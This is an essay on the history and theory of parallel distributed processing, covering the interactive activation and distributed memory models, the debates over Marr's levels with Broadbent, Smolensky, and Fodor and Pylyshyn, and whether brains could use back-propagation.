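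This explains well how people came to judge all networks by theorems about one layer, although the mathematics did not require that conclusion. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, because in 1969 nobody on either side had a practical way to train hidden units. Still, Thomas and McClelland note that several people discovered back-propagation independently, so the method may have gone unused for a time partly because few researchers were looking for it.

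James Anderson, Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen kept working on networks during the 1970s. When Rumelhart and McClelland listed their sources of inspiration, they counted Marr and Poggio's 1976 stereo network among the signs of a renaissance in parallel computing.

### Several scripts at once

Rumelhart came to networks from symbolic psychology. In *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, Rogers and McClelland (2014) describe the prevailing view from the late 1950s through the 1970s, that the mind resembles a serial computer applying ordered rules to symbols. To explain how people understand stories and everyday events, theorists proposed packages of stored knowledge, which Roger Schank called scripts, Minsky frames, and Rumelhart schemata. A restaurant script, for example, covers ordering, eating and paying.

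By 1976 Rumelhart and Andrew Ortony were arguing that people need several schemata at once to interpret an ordinary event. The PDP volumes illustrate this with a child's birthday party in a restaurant. Most people have no stored script for such a party, but they can easily imagine it. Because the party is in a restaurant, they don't expect a game of pin-the-tail-on-the-donkey, and because it is a birthday, they change their expectations about who will pay. It was very hard to write script-based programs that could combine scripts in this way.

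Sentences raise the same difficulty, because grammar and meaning each help to determine the other. Readers take the sheep to be grazing in "I saw the sheep grazing in the field" but the speaker to be flying in "I saw the grand canyon flying to New York", although the grammar allows either reading of both sentences. The surrounding words also affect what people hear. In a 1980 experiment, Isenberg and colleagues played people a sound halfway between "to" and "the". People heard "to" before "drive", which they usually think of as a verb, and "the" before "joke". A program that finishes one stage of processing before starting the next cannot easily reproduce these effects.

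Rumelhart and McClelland also argued from speed that the brain must consider many clues in parallel. A serial program takes longer with every additional clue, yet people get faster when they have more clues, even though nerve cells are slow. Marr had used the slowness of nerve cells to argue against the repeated rounds of his own stereo network. The two arguments are compatible only if the brain needs very few rounds, which neither argument establishes.

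### How a word helps its letters

The first successful model of this kind was a model of reading. The PDP volumes show three blotted characters in a row. The first could be R or P, the second E or F, and the third D or B, but readers immediately see RED. They read the same three characters as P, F and B in SPOT, FISH and DEBT. The letters in RED can be identified by considering all the possibilities at once and seeing which fit together, even though identifying any one letter seems to require already knowing the other two.

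McClelland and Rumelhart's interactive activation model, published in 1981, simulates word recognition with units for strokes, for letters in each position and for whole words. Units for compatible hypotheses excite one another, and units for rival hypotheses inhibit one another. Activity flows from letters to words and back.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose the network knows only RED, PEN and RIB, and the blotted characters leave all six possible letters active at 0.5. Each letter adds its activity to the total of any word that has it in that position, and subtracts half its activity from the total of any other word.

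| Word | Letters that fit | Support | Inhibition | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RED | R, E, D | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PEN | P, E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| RIB | R, B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

RED becomes active and sends support back to its letters. If that raises R, E and D to 0.8 each, RED's total in the next round is 2.4 − 0.75 = 1.65, while PEN and RIB stay at zero. The network settles on the word and its three letters together.

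The model's main achievement was to explain the word-superiority effect. Gerald Reicher had found in 1969 that people identify a briefly flashed letter more accurately in a word than on its own. He made them choose between two letters that both completed a word, such as D and K after WOR, so they couldn't get the answer by guessing from the other letters. Rogers and McClelland point out that the advantage for words should not occur if people finish identifying the letters before they start identifying the word. In the model, a letter in a word receives extra support from the word's unit that a letter on its own does not.

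People also see letters better in word-like nonsense such as SLET. The model can explain this without any rules of English spelling. SLET partly activates the units for similar words, such as SLED and SLOT, and together these support its letters. If this is the reason, it should not matter whether the string can be pronounced. SLNT also resembles several words, so its letters should be as easy to see as those of SLET, and much easier than those of XLQJ. McClelland and Rumelhart tested this prediction in 1982 and confirmed it. I think this is the most impressive result of the early work, because an explanation based on spelling rules would not have suggested the prediction.

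McClelland and Rumelhart chose the weights themselves, as Marr and Poggio had done, and gave every unit a meaning. But Marr and Poggio derived their connections from facts about surfaces, while McClelland and Rumelhart justified theirs mainly by how well the model fitted experiments on readers. The 1981 model did not explain why it is right for a word to influence the perception of its letters. Rogers and McClelland later offered an answer by treating a newer version of the model as one case of the general problem of finding the best interpretation of ambiguous evidence.

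### The San Diego group

The PDP project grew out of this model. Geoffrey Hinton had come to the University of California, San Diego, as a postdoctoral fellow while Rumelhart and McClelland were developing it, and he convinced them that networks of simple units had much wider uses. In December 1981 the three decided to write a book about network models, which they expected to take six months. From January 1982 they met twice a week with a group of colleagues. The group's first task was to name the models. It preferred "parallel distributed processing" to the older "associative memory" because it wanted to study processing in general as well as memory.

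The book took four years. Hinton and McClelland left San Diego after six months, and both ended up at Carnegie Mellon University, where a second group of about 15 people formed. The San Diego group ranged from five or six people to more than 15. Its members had trained in physics, mathematics, neuroscience and molecular biology as well as psychology, and included Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Most of the money came from the System Development Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. Donald Norman, whose earlier work with Rumelhart had been one of Marr's targets, arranged much of the funding.

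Rumelhart and McClelland's group committed itself to networks in early 1982, before it had back-propagation, which Rumelhart took up and persisted with later. Even in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), only one of the 26 chapters was about back-propagation, and the chapter on speech perception described a network with weights set by hand. So back-propagation cannot explain why Rumelhart and McClelland turned to networks, and their wish to combine many sources of information at once is a better explanation.

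They did change the order of work from the beginning, though. Rogers and McClelland write that PDP researchers tended to state problems in very general terms, ask how brain-like hardware might solve them, and only then turn to particular tasks, whereas Marr divided vision into precise subtasks before looking for solutions. In 1989 Rumelhart defended the new order by arguing that psychologists could ignore the hardware of computers because computers are all essentially alike, but that a brain is a different kind of machine, and its design determines which procedures are easy to run. Marr had agreed that hardware affects which procedures are easy to run, but he didn't think research should start with the hardware.

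### Why the approach spread

Papert rejected the usual explanation for the turn to networks, which is that computers had become faster. He wrote that the influential demonstrations all ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He thought supercomputers gave the movement more glamour than power. He may be right about any single demonstration. Rumelhart and colleagues' exclusive-or network needed only 2,232 presentations, a figure Papert himself cited as evidence of slow learning. But Rumelhart and colleagues repeated the training hundreds of times, and such exploratory work needs cheap computing.

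Other evidence also counts against Papert on this point. Lack of computing power had kept Marr from testing his neocortex model. HEARSAY, a 1970s speech-understanding program that inspired Rumelhart's early work on reading, failed because it needed more computing power than was available. Rumelhart and McClelland thanked their main funder for understanding their "need for computing resources".

Back-propagation mattered even more to the spread of network models than to their beginning. The most famous early network, which learned English past tenses, used an older training rule. With back-propagation, a psychologist could train a working model of a task without having a theory of it. Thomas and McClelland describe the result as an explosion of models of simplified problems in language and cognition. In 1988 McClelland and Rumelhart published a handbook, *Explorations in Parallel Distributed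 Processing*, with exercises and programs on disk. Students could use it to run the interactive activation model, or train a network by back-propagation, without writing any code.

Conferences and journals on neural networks soon followed. Researchers had been holding small annual workshops for some years, but 1987 brought the first IEEE International Conference on Neural Networks, in San Diego, and the first conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, in Denver. DARPA also commissioned a large study of neural networks that year. The journal *Neural Networks* started in 1988 and *Neural Computation* in 1989.

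Papert preferred a cultural explanation. He pointed to the awe that supercomputers inspired, the growing prestige of biology, and a general shift from hard-edged rationalism towards holistic thinking. He offered little evidence for these claims, and a mood that affected everyone cannot explain why only some researchers took up networks.

Papert's technical warning was more substantial. The demonstrations used toy problems, and no theory showed that networks would still work at a realistic size. He thought exclusive-or already hinted at trouble, because a network learns to output "yes" for either "one, zero" or "zero, one" much more easily than for both. For about two decades he seemed to be right. Thomas and McClelland acknowledge that for many years such networks did not scale up readily to vision or natural language. They eventually did so with better designs, large data sets and far more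 computing power, which Papert had dismissed as a factor.

### How far the change went

The PDP volumes, which their editors described as "too long to read straight through", sold well for technical books, and the first was in its twelfth printing by 1999. Papert recalled that at a meeting in late 1985 to plan a journal issue on artificial intelligence, he would not have believed that networks were about to become the main topic of discussion. In January 1987 the *New York Times Book Review* wrote of a cognitive counter-revolution. According to The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, Papert conceded that networks had replaced artificial intelligence as the favourite child of computer science.

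Publication records suggest a slower change. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic methods, and compared how many of each researchers cited in different periods. In the French version, *La revanche des neurones*, they report that symbolic work became dominant in the early 1960s and that networks did not clearly overtake it until the mid-1990s. Much like Olazaran, they interpret the shift as a long contest between two communities, but they put more weight on how researchers rebuilt their machines and changed their data and goals.

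They searched for symbolic terms such as "expert system" and "Prolog" and network terms such as "perceptron" and "backprop", but not for "connectionist" or "parallel distributed processing". Their counts therefore mostly reflect engineering rather than psychology, and cognitive modellers may well have moved to networks earlier. Even so, the counts are hard to reconcile with a sudden shift in 1986.

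Symbolic modellers were also developing theories in the same years. John Anderson published his ACT* theory of cognition in 1983, and in 1987 John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described Soar, a rule-based system meant to cover all intelligent behaviour. Rogers and McClelland acknowledge that these researchers knew many of the findings that had led others to networks, and were trying to make rules more graded and probabilistic. Newell believed a unified theory of psychology was within reach.

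Researchers also continued Marr's approach, especially in vision. Grimson published his work on the second stereo algorithm in 1981, and in 1985 Poggio and colleagues used regularization to bring several problems in early vision under one mathematical theory. In 1990 Anderson, who had spent years building symbolic models of mental mechanisms, proposed rational analysis. Like Marr, he wanted to begin with the problem people have to solve.

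## Do network models belong to a different level?

Some psychologists thought networks posed no threat to psychological theories, because networks describe the brain's hardware and psychology works at a different level. Donald Broadbent, one of Britain's best-known experimental psychologists, made this argument in 1985 in a comment on a new model of memory by McClelland and Rumelhart. They replied by appealing to Marr's levels, so the exchange is good evidence on whether connectionists rejected those levels.

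### A memory made of weight changes

People remember what dogs look like in general, and they also remember the dog next door. Some theories of the time explained this with a prototype, an average that the mind extracts from many examples. In others, the mind stored every experience separately and combined the records at recall. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, proposed that the mind combines experiences as they happen, by adding each one to a shared set of weights.

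Their model consists of units that all connect to one another and have activities between −1 and +1. Each unit receives an external input, e, from outside the group and an internal input, i, which is the weighted sum of the other units' activities. The units update until they settle, and then each weight changes by

Δw = S(e − i)a

Here e is the receiving unit's external input, i is its input from the other units, a is the activity of the sending unit, and S sets the size of the step. If the internal input is smaller than the external input, the rule raises the weights from positively active units. If it is larger, the rule lowers those weights. Once the two inputs match, the weights stop changing, and the other units can supply the input when the external one is missing. This "delta rule" is a version of Rosenblatt's rule for perceptrons. The model has no hidden units, and its only record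 of an experience is the change in the weights, much of which soon fades.

In one demonstration, McClelland and Rumelhart taught eight units the pattern + − + − + + − −. Before training, each unit settled at a strength of 0.5, and after ten presentations, at 0.7. Equal rates of growth and decay in activity would produce these values, because a unit with total input n would then settle at n/(n + 1). An external input of 1 gives 1/2, and adding an equal internal input gives 2/3, or about 0.7. When the units received only the first half of the pattern, they filled in the other half at a strength of 0.4.

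McClelland and Rumelhart then taught the same units a second pattern, + + − − − + − +, without losing the first. The patterns agree on units 1, 4, 6 and 7 and are opposite on the rest. Units 1 and 6 match each other in both patterns, so the weight between them roughly doubles. Units 1 and 2 match in only one, so the changes to their weight roughly cancel. As the network stores more patterns, it takes a larger fragment to recall one. Switching on unit 1 once brought back the whole first pattern, but now it brings back little more than the half that the patterns share.

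A simulation with fifty dogs shows how a prototype can emerge from such a memory. Sixteen units represented a dog's appearance and eight its name. Each dog had a new random name and was a distortion of one prototype, with a 20% chance that any visual unit's sign was flipped. A distorted dog preserves the prototype's relation between two visual units if neither sign flips or both do. The probability of this is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so for any pair of visual units, about 34 of the 50 dogs move the weight in the prototype's direction and 16 move it the other way. The random names move weights in both directions about equally often, so their effects mostly cancel out. After training, the model responded more strongly to the prototype than to any distortion of it, and it had learned no names. In another run, two dogs called Fido and Rover appeared repeatedly under their own names. The model learned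 the prototype and both of these dogs, although Rover differed from the prototype in only one visual unit.

McClelland and Rumelhart also compared the model with people, using experiments Whittlesea reported in 1983. Whittlesea's subjects copied five-letter strings and later tried to identify strings shown only briefly. In one experiment, every training string differed from a prototype string in two letters. The table shows how much training helped. For people, the figure is the increase in the chance of identifying a letter. For the model, it is the improvement in the model's response, doubled to make the scales comparable.

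| Strings in the test | People | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prototype | not tested | 0.24 |
| One letter away from the prototype | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| The training strings, two letters away | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Three letters away | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both people and the model did best on the training strings, even though other strings were closer to the prototype. When McClelland and Rumelhart trained the model on strings only one letter away from the prototype, it did better on the prototype (0.28) than on the training strings (0.24). Whittlesea had not run that experiment, but earlier studies of categories had found a similar advantage for the prototype. So the same learning rule produces something like a prototype under some conditions and memory for particular examples under others.

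### Broadbent's objection

Broadbent (1985), in *A question of levels*, accepted that the brain probably stores memories in distributed form, but denied that psychological experiments had any bearing on the matter. As Rumelhart and McClelland reported the argument in their reply, it had two premises and a conclusion:

1. Distribution is a fact about physiology, so it belongs to the implementation level.
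2. Psychological theories belong to the computational level.
3. Psychological evidence therefore cannot count for or against distributed memory.

Broadbent supported this by pointing out that a system with localised storage can perform any computation a distributed system can. He also argued that theories with local representations could account for the same experiments.

Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level, which they considered the main level of psychological theory. The computational level specifies only which function a system computes. Psychologists measure how long the computation takes, which problems are hard, and how noise affects performance, all of which depend on the representations and the procedure. For example, two sorting programs may always produce the same ordered list, even though one slows down far more as the list gets longer.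 Timing alone would give evidence about which procedure each program uses. Two models that can compute the same things may therefore still be different psychological theories.

Marr would have agreed on this point. He and Poggio had used experiments on eye movements and blurred images to choose between two procedures for stereo vision, while keeping the same theory of the task. If Broadbent's second premise were true, those experiments would not count as psychology.

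The first premise is more plausible because "distributed" has two meanings. It can mean that the physical record of each item is spread over many places. An ordinary computer could do this without any change to its programs, and the main effect would be on how well it survives damage. It can also mean that many items share the same weights, so that learning one changes the response to others. This sharing affects what a person generalises and confuses, and it produces the results in the table. Broadbent's premise is true only of physical spread. McClelland and Rumelhart had been careful about this distinction and did not criticise rival models as physiologically implausible, because nothing in those models ruled out distributed storage in the brain.

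They also identified a difference that experiments could test between models that use the delta rule and models that store each experience separately. Separate-storage models usually store a complete copy every time. Under the delta rule, learning depends on the error, e − i. If an item is repeated immediately, the error is small and the model learns little. If it is repeated after some forgetting, the error is larger and the model learns more. This fits the common finding that people learn better when they space out their practice.

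Still, the models were harder to tell apart than the reply might suggest. McClelland and Rumelhart conceded that, in most of their simulations, models with separate storage made the same predictions. The way they turned stimuli into patterns was also a problem. The delta rule can learn a set of patterns perfectly only if each unit's input is a weighted sum of the other units' activities. Exclusive-or breaks this condition, because if one unit is active only when exactly one of two others is, no weighted sum of those two can predict it. In 1981 Medin and Schwanenflugel had found that people can learn categories that no weighted sum of separate features can distinguish. McClelland and Rumelhart answered that the model could learn them too if the pattern for each feature depended on the features around it, but they admitted that there were too many ways to do this to know which was right. If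 a modeller can change the encoding after seeing the results, a poor fit is only weak evidence against the learning rule.

### Programming languages and physics

Rumelhart and McClelland thought that many colleagues who raised the question of levels had programming languages in mind. People can read Pascal fairly easily. A program called a compiler translates it into assembly code, which spells out the operations of a particular kind of processor. On this analogy, an ordinary psychological theory is the Pascal program and a network model is the assembly code. Both can be correct, but there seems to be little reason to bother with the more laborious description.

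Rumelhart and McClelland considered the analogy misleading. An assembly program is certain to have an exact Pascal equivalent only if a compiler produced it from Pascal. Programmers can also write assembly code directly, and most of the programs they could write this way have no exact Pascal equivalent. Since no compiler guarantees a match between theories of the mind, a simple high-level theory may fit a network only roughly.

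This shows that an exact high-level description need not exist, but it doesn't rule one out. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland went further in *PDP Models and General Issues in Cognitive Science*, saying there was every reason to suppose that most of the brain's programming takes place at the lower level, which would make an exact high-level description unlikely. This further claim needed separate evidence, and it was much of what their critics disputed.

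The programming analogy also shows when it is harmless to ignore the lower level. In McClamrock's example, a program in the language LISP can retrieve the first item on a list of students without specifying how the computer represents the list. That description is adequate because every suitable machine returns the same item. A theory of memory could leave out storage in the same way if "retrieve the record of Rover" always returned the record of Rover. In the distributed model, it may return a blend of Rover and other dogs, and the blend depends on what else is stored in the weights. Experiments would have to determine whether human memory behaves like this.

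Rumelhart and McClelland preferred an analogy suggested by Paul Smolensky, another member of the PDP group. Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory make the same predictions about most everyday objects, and the Newtonian calculations are much simpler. But Newtonian mechanics is an approximation that fails in some situations, and quantum theory explains when and why. Rumelhart and McClelland held that prototypes and rules are likewise useful approximations to what networks do.

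McClelland and Rumelhart's example was Morton's logogen model of 1969, in which each word has its own detector, or logogen, that becomes easier to trigger each time the person recognises the word. Recognising a word does make it easier to recognise again, but the benefit shrinks if the word was first spoken and then printed, or if the speaker changes. It is therefore unclear whether a word has one logogen, three, or "two and a half". Their distributed model does not require choosing a number. When they tested it, an earlier pattern helped most if it was identical to the test pattern, less if it was similar, and least if it was unrelated.

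The physics analogy fits the memory model well as an account of approximation. The simulations of Whittlesea's experiments indicate when a prototype theory should work (many examples, or examples close to the prototype) and when it should fail (a few distant ones). However, accepting the analogy means accepting part of Broadbent's point, because it puts network models at a finer grain than other psychological theories. Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged that he was "partly right" about this. Their defence still holds, because theories at different grains can compete wherever their predictions differ. It also leaves a lot of room for the older theories. Engineers design bridges without using quantum mechanics, and in 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland accepted that symbolic models might sometimes give the simplest account.

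The levels in this analogy are degrees of detail, whereas McClamrock read Marr's levels as kinds of question. Logogens and overlapping patterns are both answers to Marr's question about representations and procedures. Much of the confusion in the exchange came from using "level" in both senses.

### Between symbols and neurons

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) developed the physics analogy into a general account of where network models belong. At Smolensky's "conceptual level", a theory's elements are things people consciously think about, such as the words "go" and "went". At the "subconceptual level", they are finer features. In Rumelhart and McClelland's network for English past tenses, these included whether a rounded sound comes between a front sound and a back one. Neurons are at a lower level still, and Smolensky warned against treating a network's units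 as neurons, since such models leave out many general properties of the cortex.

Symbolic theories get their power from complicated operations on elements with simple meanings. Network units can do only simple sums, so Smolensky reasoned that the meanings in a network must be more complicated and that concepts must have distributed representations. He hypothesised that a complete, formal and precise account of intuition is generally possible only at the level of the units, not in terms of concepts.

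Smolensky made an exception for people who consciously follow rules, as a beginner in physics does. A symbolic program should describe their behaviour well, and he sketched how a network might produce it. Suppose the network has learned to understand language and has stored a sentence of the form "if this happens, do that". When the condition occurs, the network retrieves the whole sentence from that fragment and carries out the instruction. It can interpret only one instruction at a time, so the steps come one after another. Meanwhile, each performance trains the weights that connect the situation directly to the response. Eventually the response comes before the network has time to recall the rule, which could explain why skilled people are often unaware of following any rule. Smolensky admitted that nobody could build such a network at the time.

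Smolensky argued that the question of levels matters even though computers can simulate networks and networks can simulate computers. The symbols in a computer simulation of a network stand for activities and weights, not for dogs or verbs, so the simulation doesn't turn the network into a theory about operations on concepts. The dispute is over whether the exact laws of thought apply to concepts or to something smaller. Smolensky wrote that if symbolic programs turned out to give exact and complete accounts of intuition, networks would be mere implementations, and his research programme would have suffered "a genuine defeat".

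This claim was clearer than Rumelhart and McClelland's because it included a result that would refute it, but it was a hypothesis with little evidence. Smolensky thought a serious empirical assessment was at least a decade away, and that it was "far from clear" whether networks had enough computational power for high-level thought.

### The problem of structured thoughts

The most influential attempt to show that networks are only implementations was Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also published in 1988. They counted a level as cognitive if its states represent something in the world. Units or patterns that stand for features and words meet this criterion, so Fodor and Pylyshyn asked whether representations in networks have the right structure, rather than dismissing networks as physiology from the outset, as Broadbent had.

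Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer "A" from "A and B". One writes symbols on a tape and follows the rule that whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The same rule lets it infer "C" from "C and D", and it works for expressions of any length. The other machine is a network with one node for "A and B", another for "A", and a connection that lets the first activate the second. The node for "A and B" doesn't contain the node for "A" as a part. Inferring "C" from "C and D" takes another pair of nodes and another connection.

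Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that people who can think one thing can also think related things. Anyone who can think that a dog chased a cat can also think that a cat chased a dog. This is what one would expect if thoughts have parts that can change places. A network that only adds together its patterns for "dog", "cat" and "chase" gets the same total for both thoughts, so it can't distinguish them. A modeller can add units for "dog as chaser" and "dog as chased", but a network that can represent one of the thoughts might still be unable to represent the other.

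Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that this leads to a dilemma. If a network has no structured representations, it fails to explain systematic thought. If it has them, and its operations depend on their structure, it implements a symbolic system, and the symbolic theory is the one that explains the thinking. Calling the patterns distributed doesn't avoid the dilemma, because a pattern can cover many units without having parts that mean anything. The resemblance to the brain doesn't avoid it either, because the VAX, a popular computer of the time, was also a network in which signals triggered changes in threshold-like elements, yet it ran ordinary symbolic programs.

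McClelland and Rumelhart had already admitted in 1985 that existing connectionist models could not represent complex structures flexibly enough. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland replied to a similar objection about sentences nested inside one another. They doubted that a theory of language needed to handle such nesting flawlessly, because people can hardly understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". That is a fair point about very complicated sentences, but it does not explain why "dogs" and "cats" can so easily change places in a simple one.

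Smolensky's position suggests a way out of the dilemma. A network's representations might behave mostly, but not exactly, like structured symbols. Such a network could explain why thought is largely systematic without implementing a symbolic program, since an implementation has to follow its program exactly. Fodor and Pylyshyn would ask why the approximation is so good, and in 1988 nobody could answer by pointing to a working network.

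The other half of the dilemma also has a weakness. A network that implements a symbolic system is irrelevant to psychology only if the levels are autonomous, so that facts about the implementation never help to explain behaviour. But Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves described behaviour as the joint effect of symbol manipulation and the medium that carries it out. They also called it an empirical question whether the fading of a memory belongs in the cognitive theory or in the theory of its implementation. If so, we can learn something about implementation from experiments on forgetting, which Broadbent had denied. Marr's levels aren't autonomous in this sense either, since he held that the hardware affects which procedures are practical.

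Calling network models "implementation" therefore resolves less than either side supposed. The dispute was mostly about architecture, which Fodor and Pylyshyn defined as the basic operations and resources that a user's manual for the mind would list. Marr's scheme has no separate level for architecture. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, argued in 2025 that computational architecture should be treated as a level of its own. The PDP group's proposals would fit quite well there. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland suggested that theorists of higher thought could treat "relax into the best overall interpretation of the current input", or "retrieve the memory that best matches it and fill in plausible details", as a basic operation. These are claims about what the mind can do in a single step, and they don't specify which neurons do it or what tasks it is for.

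### What the exchange shows about Marr's levels

In 1985 Rumelhart and McClelland kept Marr's three levels and accused Broadbent of dropping one of them. They wrote that the computational and implementation levels mark the boundaries of psychology and that their own main concerns lay in between, and they wanted finer distinctions within the algorithmic level. Later connectionists also used the levels to state how they differed from others. In 2008 Rogers and McClelland argued that PDP differs at all three levels from Bayesian models, which begin with a theory of the task. Their argument assumes that there is a computational level.

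Connectionists were not the only ones to take ideas from a machine. In an article based on a 1986 talk, McClelland pointed out that symbolic theories of language, problem solving and knowledge had also come to psychology from research on implementation, specifically from efforts to make conventional computers behave intelligently.

It is harder to say whether McClelland and Rumelhart did the work that Marr's top level requires. For the memory model, the theory they called "implicit" is fairly easy to find. The model learns to predict each part of a pattern from the other parts, which is useful because a fragment can then bring back the whole. They stated the exact condition under which the delta rule succeeds. They also explained why sharing weights helps. When the world is regular, a memory of limited size can hold more with shared weights than with separate records. This covers both what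 the model computes and why, though they worked it out without following Marr's order.

McClelland and Rumelhart's account starts with stimuli already coded as patterns of plus and minus ones. Marr's theory of stereo vision started from surfaces and light, and explained which marks in the two images the brain should match. McClelland and Rumelhart had no comparable theory of which features of a dog or a word a memory should encode. They called their choices "rather ad hoc" and said that one of the most important remaining problems was to stop relying on the modeller to assign the patterns.

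## Simplified neurons and fixed wiring

The PDP group started from the brain's hardware, but the units and connections in its models only loosely resemble nerve cells and synapses. Neuroscientists objected to this early on, and in 2025 Robert Worden objected that the wiring of such networks is static. Both objections are about the implementation level, but they matter at the levels above if the missing details affect what a network can compute.

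### What PDP took from the brain

Rumelhart and McClelland distinguished in 1986 between modelling neurons and "neurally inspired modeling" of cognitive processes. Someone who models neurons tries to reproduce the behaviour of particular cells or circuits. A neurally inspired model of reading has to reproduce the behaviour of readers, and borrows only general facts about the brain that few neuroscientists would dispute. These are the main ones they used:

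| Fact about the brain | What they concluded |
| --- | --- |
| Neurons take milliseconds, perhaps tens of milliseconds, to respond | Perception and most recall must finish within about 100 successive steps |
| The brain has 10 to 100 billion neurons | Very many units work at the same time |
| A cortical neuron has 1,000 to 100,000 input synapses, and a few incoming spikes rarely make it fire | Decisions come from many units acting together, not from single units |
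| Learning changes the connections between neurons | Knowledge is in the weights |
| Neurons excite or inhibit one another and send only a few bits per second | Units exchange numbers of limited precision, not symbols |
| Performance usually declines gradually as damage increases | No single unit is essential |
| No part of the cortex controls all the others | The network needs no central controller |

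The computer scientist Jerome Feldman proposed the limit of 100 steps because people recognise things in a few hundred milliseconds and a neuron needs a few milliseconds for each step. The limit is hard to reconcile with the idea that units exchange graded numbers, which Rumelhart and McClelland sometimes equated with average firing rates. If a single cell takes 50 milliseconds to convey even a coarse rate, as Marr estimated, half a second allows about ten steps, not 100. Each unit could instead stand for a group of cells, so that the receiving cells can count spikes across the group without waiting for them to accumulate. Units could also pass on partial results continuously, as Rumelhart and McClelland believed neurons do.

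They also estimated how many synapses separate cortical neurons. If each neuron connects to 1,000 others, a signal can reach up to a billion cells in three steps and a trillion in four, which is more than the brain has. On this estimate, any two cortical neurons are at most about four synapses apart.

### What PDP left out

Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged what their models lacked. Neurons send spikes, whose timing may matter, while PDP units pass on numbers. Most cortical cells either excite or inhibit the cells they connect to, but a PDP unit can do both. The brain has perhaps hundreds of types of neuron and many chemical transmitters, whereas PDP units are nearly all alike. Chemicals also spread through whole regions of the brain, and Rumelhart and McClelland thought these chemicals might adjust a network to perform different tasks in different situations. Apart from an account of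 amnesia, their models mostly left out these effects.

In their defence, Rumelhart and McClelland argued that modellers proceed by successive approximation and that a unit need not correspond to a neuron. The interactive activation model implies that some physical state of the brain amounts to suspecting that the second letter of a word is H or A, and that this state can lead to others. It does not imply that the brain has a cell for the letter H. Rumelhart and McClelland were willing to let neuroscientists identify the mechanism that produces such states, but admitted that this was risky, because the mechanism often affects exactly which function a system computes.

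### Could a brain use back-propagation?

Francis Crick co-wrote a chapter of the PDP volumes on the anatomy of the cortex, but he also became a prominent critic. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he wrote that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". Quanta Magazine (2021) names him as the most notable of those who said back-propagation could never work in real brains. However, in an interview for Web of Stories, he called parallel distributed processing "more brain-like" than conventional computing and thought ideas based on it were likely to become more useful, though he added that nobody could be sure.

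The main difficulty is the backward pass, which uses the weight of each connection to work out how the sending unit affected the error. A computer can look up the weight. In a brain, the weight is the strength of a synapse at the far end of a fibre that carries signals forward, so there is no obvious way for that information to reach the sending neuron. The brain would seem to need a second set of fibres running backwards, whose synapses always matched the strengths of their forward counterparts. Rumelhart and McClelland noted that connections between brain regions usually run in both directions, but this does not show that their strengths match synapse by synapse.

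Back-propagation also needs a correct answer to compare with the output. Ajemian (2019), in slides for an MIT lecture, pointed out that the cerebellum has fibres that look like a teaching signal, but that the cerebral cortex has nothing similar. This objection is weaker for networks that learn to predict their next input, because that input then provides the correct answer.

Later theorists looked for ways to do without exact copies of the weights. In feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random weights. If a hidden unit affects the output through a weight of 2 and its feedback weight is 0.5, it receives a correction a quarter of the right size but in the right direction, so the error still falls. With a feedback weight of −0.5, the correction would at first point the wrong way, but training tends to bring the forward weights into rough agreement with the feedback weights.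 Another method, target propagation, sends back target activities for the hidden units instead of errors. Other theorists have proposed circuits in which feedback alters the neurons' activity, so that each synapse can learn from the activity of the two cells it joins.

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues found in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* that many of these methods did well at recognising handwritten digits. On two harder sets of photographs, variants of feedback alignment and target propagation did significantly worse than back-propagation, especially in networks whose units each receive input from only part of the image, as cells in the visual cortex do. Even so, Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues wrote in *Backpropagation and the brain* that advances in neuroscience and the success of artificial networks had revived interest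 in whether back-propagation can help explain learning in the cortex. Hinton co-wrote both articles.

If brains do not learn by back-propagation, it is less clear what researchers can learn about them from a trained network. Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, argued that modellers who use the method cannot justify their models by claiming that the models resemble the brain. A pocket calculator gets the same products as a person but multiplies in a different way, so nobody should study calculators to learn how people multiply. Berkeley's alternative justification was that hidden units detect features of the input that help to solve the task. If every network that learns a task comes to rely on the same features, psychologists can test whether people rely on them too. That seems reasonable for a model of what an adult can do. It is less helpful for a model of how children learn, which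 has to match the learning process as well as the result.

In *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science*, McClelland (2009) recalled that Rumelhart had not let worries about biological implausibility constrain his thinking, and wrote that Rumelhart would not have developed the method if he had. The PDP group evidently drew ideas from facts about the brain without requiring every idea to fit them.

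### How complicated is one neuron?

Rumelhart and McClelland doubted that a single neuron computes anything much more complex than one instruction in a digital computer. Research on dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its input, suggests they were wrong.

The effect of one input on a real dendrite can depend on which neighbouring inputs are active, unlike in most PDP units. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that predicting the output of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, requires a network with a hidden layer representing the dendrites. In more recent experiments, researchers found dendrites that respond most strongly to a stimulus just at their threshold and more weakly to a larger one. Unlike a single threshold unit, such a dendrite can compute exclusive-or, because one active input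 produces a strong response and two together produce a weaker one.

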